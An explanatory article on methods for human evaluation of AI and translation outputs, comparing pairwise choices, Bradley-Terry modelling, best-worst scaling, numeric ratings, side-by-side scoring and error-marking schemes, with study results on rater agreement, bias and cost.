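Evaluators can release a table with one row per score, listing the output, the model, the criterion, the time and an anonymous code for the rater. Other researchers can then test for rater severity and drift. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish were able to reanalyze OpenAI's summary ratings because the data identified the rater behind each score.

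## Comparing outputs instead of scoring them

A rater who chooses between two outputs doesn't have to decide what a 7 means. The rater's offset cancels because it applies to both outputs, even if it has drifted since last month, since the rater judges both at the same time. Centrality also matters less because the rater doesn't have to turn an impression into a number. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) gives this as a reason to prefer comparisons, which avoid raters' tendencies to give "inflated or conservative evaluations". The stable ranking that Chen and colleagues found on Chatbot Arena in 2024 fits this argument.

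### From choices to a scale

The Bradley-Terry model turns choices into a quality estimate for each output or model:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(quality of A − quality of B))

If A has a quality of 1.2 and B has 0.5, the difference is 0.7 and A should win 67 per cent of the time. Software estimates the qualities that make the raters' choices most likely. Suppose A beats B in 67 per cent of comparisons and B beats C in 73 per cent. The differences in quality are 0.7 and 1.0, so the model predicts that A would beat C 85 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

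The Bradley-Terry model is closely related to the Rasch model. Suppose a rater with severity *s* independently passes output A with odds of e^(quality of A − *s*) and output B with odds of e^(quality of B − *s*). When the rater passes only one of them, the odds that it is A are the first odds divided by the second. Severity cancels, leaving e^(quality of A − quality of B).

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) uses the Bradley-Terry model to rank systems that generate speech in Indian languages. Raters hear two anonymous recordings of the same sentence and choose one or answer "both good" or "both bad". The study refits the model to 500 random resamples of the choices and ranks one system above another only if its whole confidence interval is above the other's.

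As with linkage between raters, the comparisons have to connect all the models, and the pattern of connections affects how accurate the estimates are. According to *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), comparing every model with every other is about as efficient as comparing them all with one central model. A chain, in which each model is compared only with its neighbours, is much less efficient. For a fixed number of comparisons, doubling the number of models multiplies the worst-case total squared error by about four in the first two designs and by roughly eight or more in a chain.

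### Tests of choices against scores

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Some workers gave numeric answers, and the others saw the same items in pairs and chose the one with the higher value. The researchers then turned the numeric answers into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher.

| Task | Errors in direct choices | Errors in choices derived from numbers |
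|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Relevance of search results* | 22% | 27% |
| Quality of product taglines* | 29% | 31% |

*These tasks had no right answer, so the figures show how often workers disagreed.

Choosing was more accurate in every task, but the gains were small for search results and taglines, the two tasks most like rating AI outputs. Workers also finished the comparisons faster, although part of the difference may come from giving one answer per pair instead of two. The choices derived from ratings compare two numbers from the same person, so that person's offset cancels out, and the lower error rates of direct choices must have another cause, such as less noise.

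Best-worst scaling gets more information from each choice. The rater sees four items and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, the evaluator knows the order of five of the six pairs, all except B and C. An item's score is the percentage of times raters pick it as best minus the percentage they pick it as worst.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Crowd workers judged how positive each term was, with about 64,000 annotations in each format. The researchers repeatedly split each set of annotations in half and correlated the rankings from the two halves. The average correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The difference was much larger for difficult phrases, such as positive phrases containing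 a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17.

Best-worst scaling also needed only three annotations per term to reach 0.95, while the rating scale needed ten. But each best-worst annotation covers four terms, so raters read 12 terms for every 10 with the rating scale. The extra reading takes little time when the items are single words, but reading is most of the work with long chatbot answers, so best-worst scaling might not save any effort there.

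More recent work also finds higher agreement for comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts both compare and rate 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. Kendall's *W*, which measures how well several rankings agree (1 is perfect), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The comparisons provided more data, since each painting appeared in about 24 of them per expert and criterion but received only one rating. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalized the number of judgments. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that comparisons were faster and more consistent than ratings in a small test with image captions.

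The gain was smaller in translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, the same professional translators judged pairs of systems in different formats. When they marked errors in one translation at a time, their agreement on which translation was better (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.22 for Chinese-English and 0.23 for English-German. When they chose between two translations, it was 0.24 for both. Choosing also cost about a third less, which may be the better reason to use it.

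### When ratings and choices disagree

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score single answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, from 1 to 7. Separately, people chose the better of two answers or called them equal. For 500 pairs, the scores and the choices led to the same verdict only 41 per cent of the time.

In most of the disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. This happened in 45 per cent of pairs, while the formats produced opposite winners in only 14 per cent. Ratings produced more ties, probably because most answers scored above 4 and many got a 7, which left little room to separate them.

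People also disagreed often when they used the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others, counting half a match when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 per cent agreement. Under the same rule, ratings and choices agreed about 63 per cent of the time. The two figures may be based on different numbers of people per verdict, but they suggest that changing the format matters no more than changing the rater.

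The format could still affect training. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. When people chose between each version's answers and a reference model's, Alpaca without a reward model won 33.9 per cent of the time, the ratings version 39.2 per cent and the choices version 45.1 per cent. When people scored the answers instead, the ratings version gained about 5 points over Alpaca and the choices version about 4. They conclude that each evaluation format favours models trained on the same format. The first result supports this, but the one-point difference in the second could easily be chance with 553 prompts.

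### What a choice leaves out

A choice between two outputs doesn't show whether either is acceptable, so if every model improves equally, the choices stay the same. A "both are bad" button records some of this information, but the results then depend again on how severe raters are and how their standards drift.

A choice also doesn't show how much better the winner is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, worth 100 units to the user. Model B gives slightly better answers on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far more useful. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only choices can always find the most preferred model, because people with very different priorities can make the same choices.

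The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of a difference from how often people choose one output over the other, not from how much they care about the difference. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model treats both differences as equally large.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took only 6 to 10 per cent longer than asking which answer they preferred. A model trained on the payments predicted new payments with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on choices. But the model trained on choices was not trained on payments, so part of its error may come from using different units. Asking for a difference removes a rater's offset but not their slope, since some people name larger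 sums than others for every comparison. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each person's payments by their standard deviation, which has the same weakness as a z-score if people judged different mixes of answers.

Comparison studies that share no system have no common scale. Suppose one study finds that A beats B 67 per cent of the time, and another finds that C beats D equally often. C and D could both be much better than A and B, or much worse, because the win rates depend only on the difference in quality within each pair. Absolute scores avoid this problem only if the two studies' raters are equally severe.

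### Position, length and style

An offset cancels only if it applies to both outputs. If a rater favours whichever answer comes first, the difference in quality gets an extra term:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(quality of A − quality of B + bonus))

If the answer shown first gets a bonus of 0.3, it beats an equally good answer 57 per cent of the time. An evaluator can keep this bonus from favouring either model by showing each model's answer first equally often. Balancing the order doesn't correct for a preference for long answers or bulleted lists, because a model that writes them gets the bonus in either position.

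There is little evidence here that people choose longer answers regardless of quality. Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference in length between the answers people chose and those they rejected. But they had capped the answers at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so length could not vary much. Long texts may also lower agreement. In the translation study, agreement in both side-by-side formats was highest for the shortest segments, perhaps because two long texts are harder to keep in mind.

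Choosing between outputs may make judges more sensitive to style than scoring them does. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave weaker answers superficial features that language-model judges favour. These features flipped about 35 per cent of the judges' choices but only 9 per cent of verdicts based on absolute scores. A likely reason is that a slight preference can decide a close choice without moving a score by a whole point. The test used automated judges, so the size of the effect in people is unknown.

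### Why scores still carry information

Discarding the scores and keeping only each rater's ranking of the outputs can waste information, even when raters use numbers in completely different ways. Wang and Shah (2018) prove this in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, assuming only that each rater gives better items higher scores.

Wang and Shah's simplest case has two items and two raters, with each rater scoring one randomly assigned item. Neither rater has compared the items, so anyone who uses only rankings has to guess and will be right half the time. Choosing the item with the higher score may be no better. Suppose the items have qualities of 0.8 and 0.3, one rater reports the true quality, and the other adds 1. The lenient rater's item always gets the higher score, but it is the better item only half the time. They prove that for every fixed rule, there is some case like this in which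 the rule does no better than guessing.

Their solution is to choose the higher-scoring item at random, with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores:

chance of choosing the higher-scoring item = ½ × (1 + gap ÷ (1 + gap))

| Who scores the better item | Scores (better, worse) | Gap | Chance of choosing the better item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate rater | 0.8, 1.3 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Lenient rater | 1.8, 0.3 | 1.5 | 80% |

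Each assignment is equally likely, so the rule is right 57 per cent of the time. It works because the gap is larger when the lenient rater has the better item, and the rule gives more weight to large gaps. The evaluator doesn't need to know which rater is lenient or by how much.

The advantage can be tiny. If the lenient rater adds 10 points instead of 1, the rule is right only 50.2 per cent of the time. When both raters report the true quality, the random rule is right only 67 per cent of the time, while choosing the higher score is always right. Few developers would want to choose between models this way, but the proof shows that badly calibrated scores can contain more information than a ranking.

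Wang and Shah's proof is consistent with the experiments in which choosing was more accurate, because it compares scores with the order that the same scores imply. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, people's direct choices contained fewer mistakes than an order derived from other people's scores. Wang and Shah accept that direct choices can be more accurate in quick online tasks, and they aim their result at careful work such as reviewing scientific papers.

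### Anchoring choices to a scale

Zhao and colleagues combined the two formats. They estimated the paintings' qualities from the comparisons, then selected anchor paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on. A curve fitted to the anchors converts quality into a score from 1 to 5:

score = 1 + 4 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* × quality + *b*))

Here *a* and *b* set the spread and position of the scores. Two methods of estimating quality, one of them a version of Bradley-Terry that allows ties, produced scores that differed by an average of 0.16 points with anchors and 0.28 without. Anchors make the scores depend less on the method, but the scores can still be wrong. If all five experts scored a painting one point too high, their close agreement would make it look like a good anchor.

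### Scoring outputs side by side

Raters can also see several outputs together and still score each one. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this with professional translators who judged English-Japanese translations from nine AI systems and a human. They saw one to four translations of a document at a time, marked errors, and scored each translation from 0 to 100 in steps of five, with a written description for each part of the scale.

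| Translations on screen | Time per segment | Average difference between two raters | Average difference when one rater repeats | Errors marked per segment | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 | 79.7 |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 76.9 |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 76.8 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing raters three translations at once, which cut rating time by 31 per cent and gave the best agreement between raters. The evidence for better quality is weaker than the evidence for speed. Raters marked about a fifth fewer errors with three translations on screen than with one, so they may have saved some of the time by looking less closely. The gap between the best and worst systems' averages also shrank, from 22.4 to 18.7 points, and the difference between raters shrank by about the same proportion.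 Rankings from part of the data matched the full ranking only slightly better than they did with one translation.

Average scores rose by 4 to 7 points when raters saw more than one translation, although the written scale stayed the same. Developers who want to compare scores over time should therefore keep the number of outputs on screen constant.

A translation scored only about half a point lower when shown next to stronger translations, and its position made little difference. Because the study chose at random which translations appeared together, neither effect should favour a particular system.

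### Marking errors instead of giving a score

Raters can mark errors instead of choosing a number. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a method developed for evaluating translations, the rater marks each error, names its type and says whether it is minor or major. A formula then turns the marks into a score. If a minor error costs 1 point and a major error 5, a translation with two minor errors and one major error loses 7 points, regardless of how the rater would interpret a numeric scale.

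Raters still have to decide what counts as an error, and a strict rater will mark more. In the translation comparison, one Chinese-English annotator marked so many more errors than the others that the researchers excluded that person's segments from the main analysis. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), which introduces another error-marking method called RATE, reports a similar difference between groups. Highly skilled translators using RATE marked 90 per cent of the errors that WMT's raters had found, but WMT's raters had found only 21 per cent of those marked with RATE. If each mark matches at most one other, the RATE group marked about four times as many errors. The paper concludes that they noticed subtler problems. They may also have marked harmless wording, and the 90 per cent figure can't rule this out, because a rater who marked everything would match all of the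 other group's errors.

Showing raters two translations together makes their marking fairer. When both contained the same error, Chinese-English translators marked it identically 27 per cent of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68 per cent if they saw them side by side. The English-German figures were 45 and 79 per cent. When marking is inconsistent, one system can lose points for a mistake that the rater overlooked in the other.

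Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the translators did the separate marking in 2023 and the side-by-side marking in 2024. Consistency between systems that never appeared together also rose, by about half as much. The researchers suggest that side-by-side work sharpened the translators' standards in general, but an extra year of experience could have done the same. A better test would randomly assign the formats during the same weeks.

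Marked errors are also easier to check than scores. If one rater gives a translation 60 and another gives it 80, a supervisor can't tell from the numbers who is right. But if the first rater has marked a mistranslated dose, the supervisor can check the original to see whether the second rater missed it.
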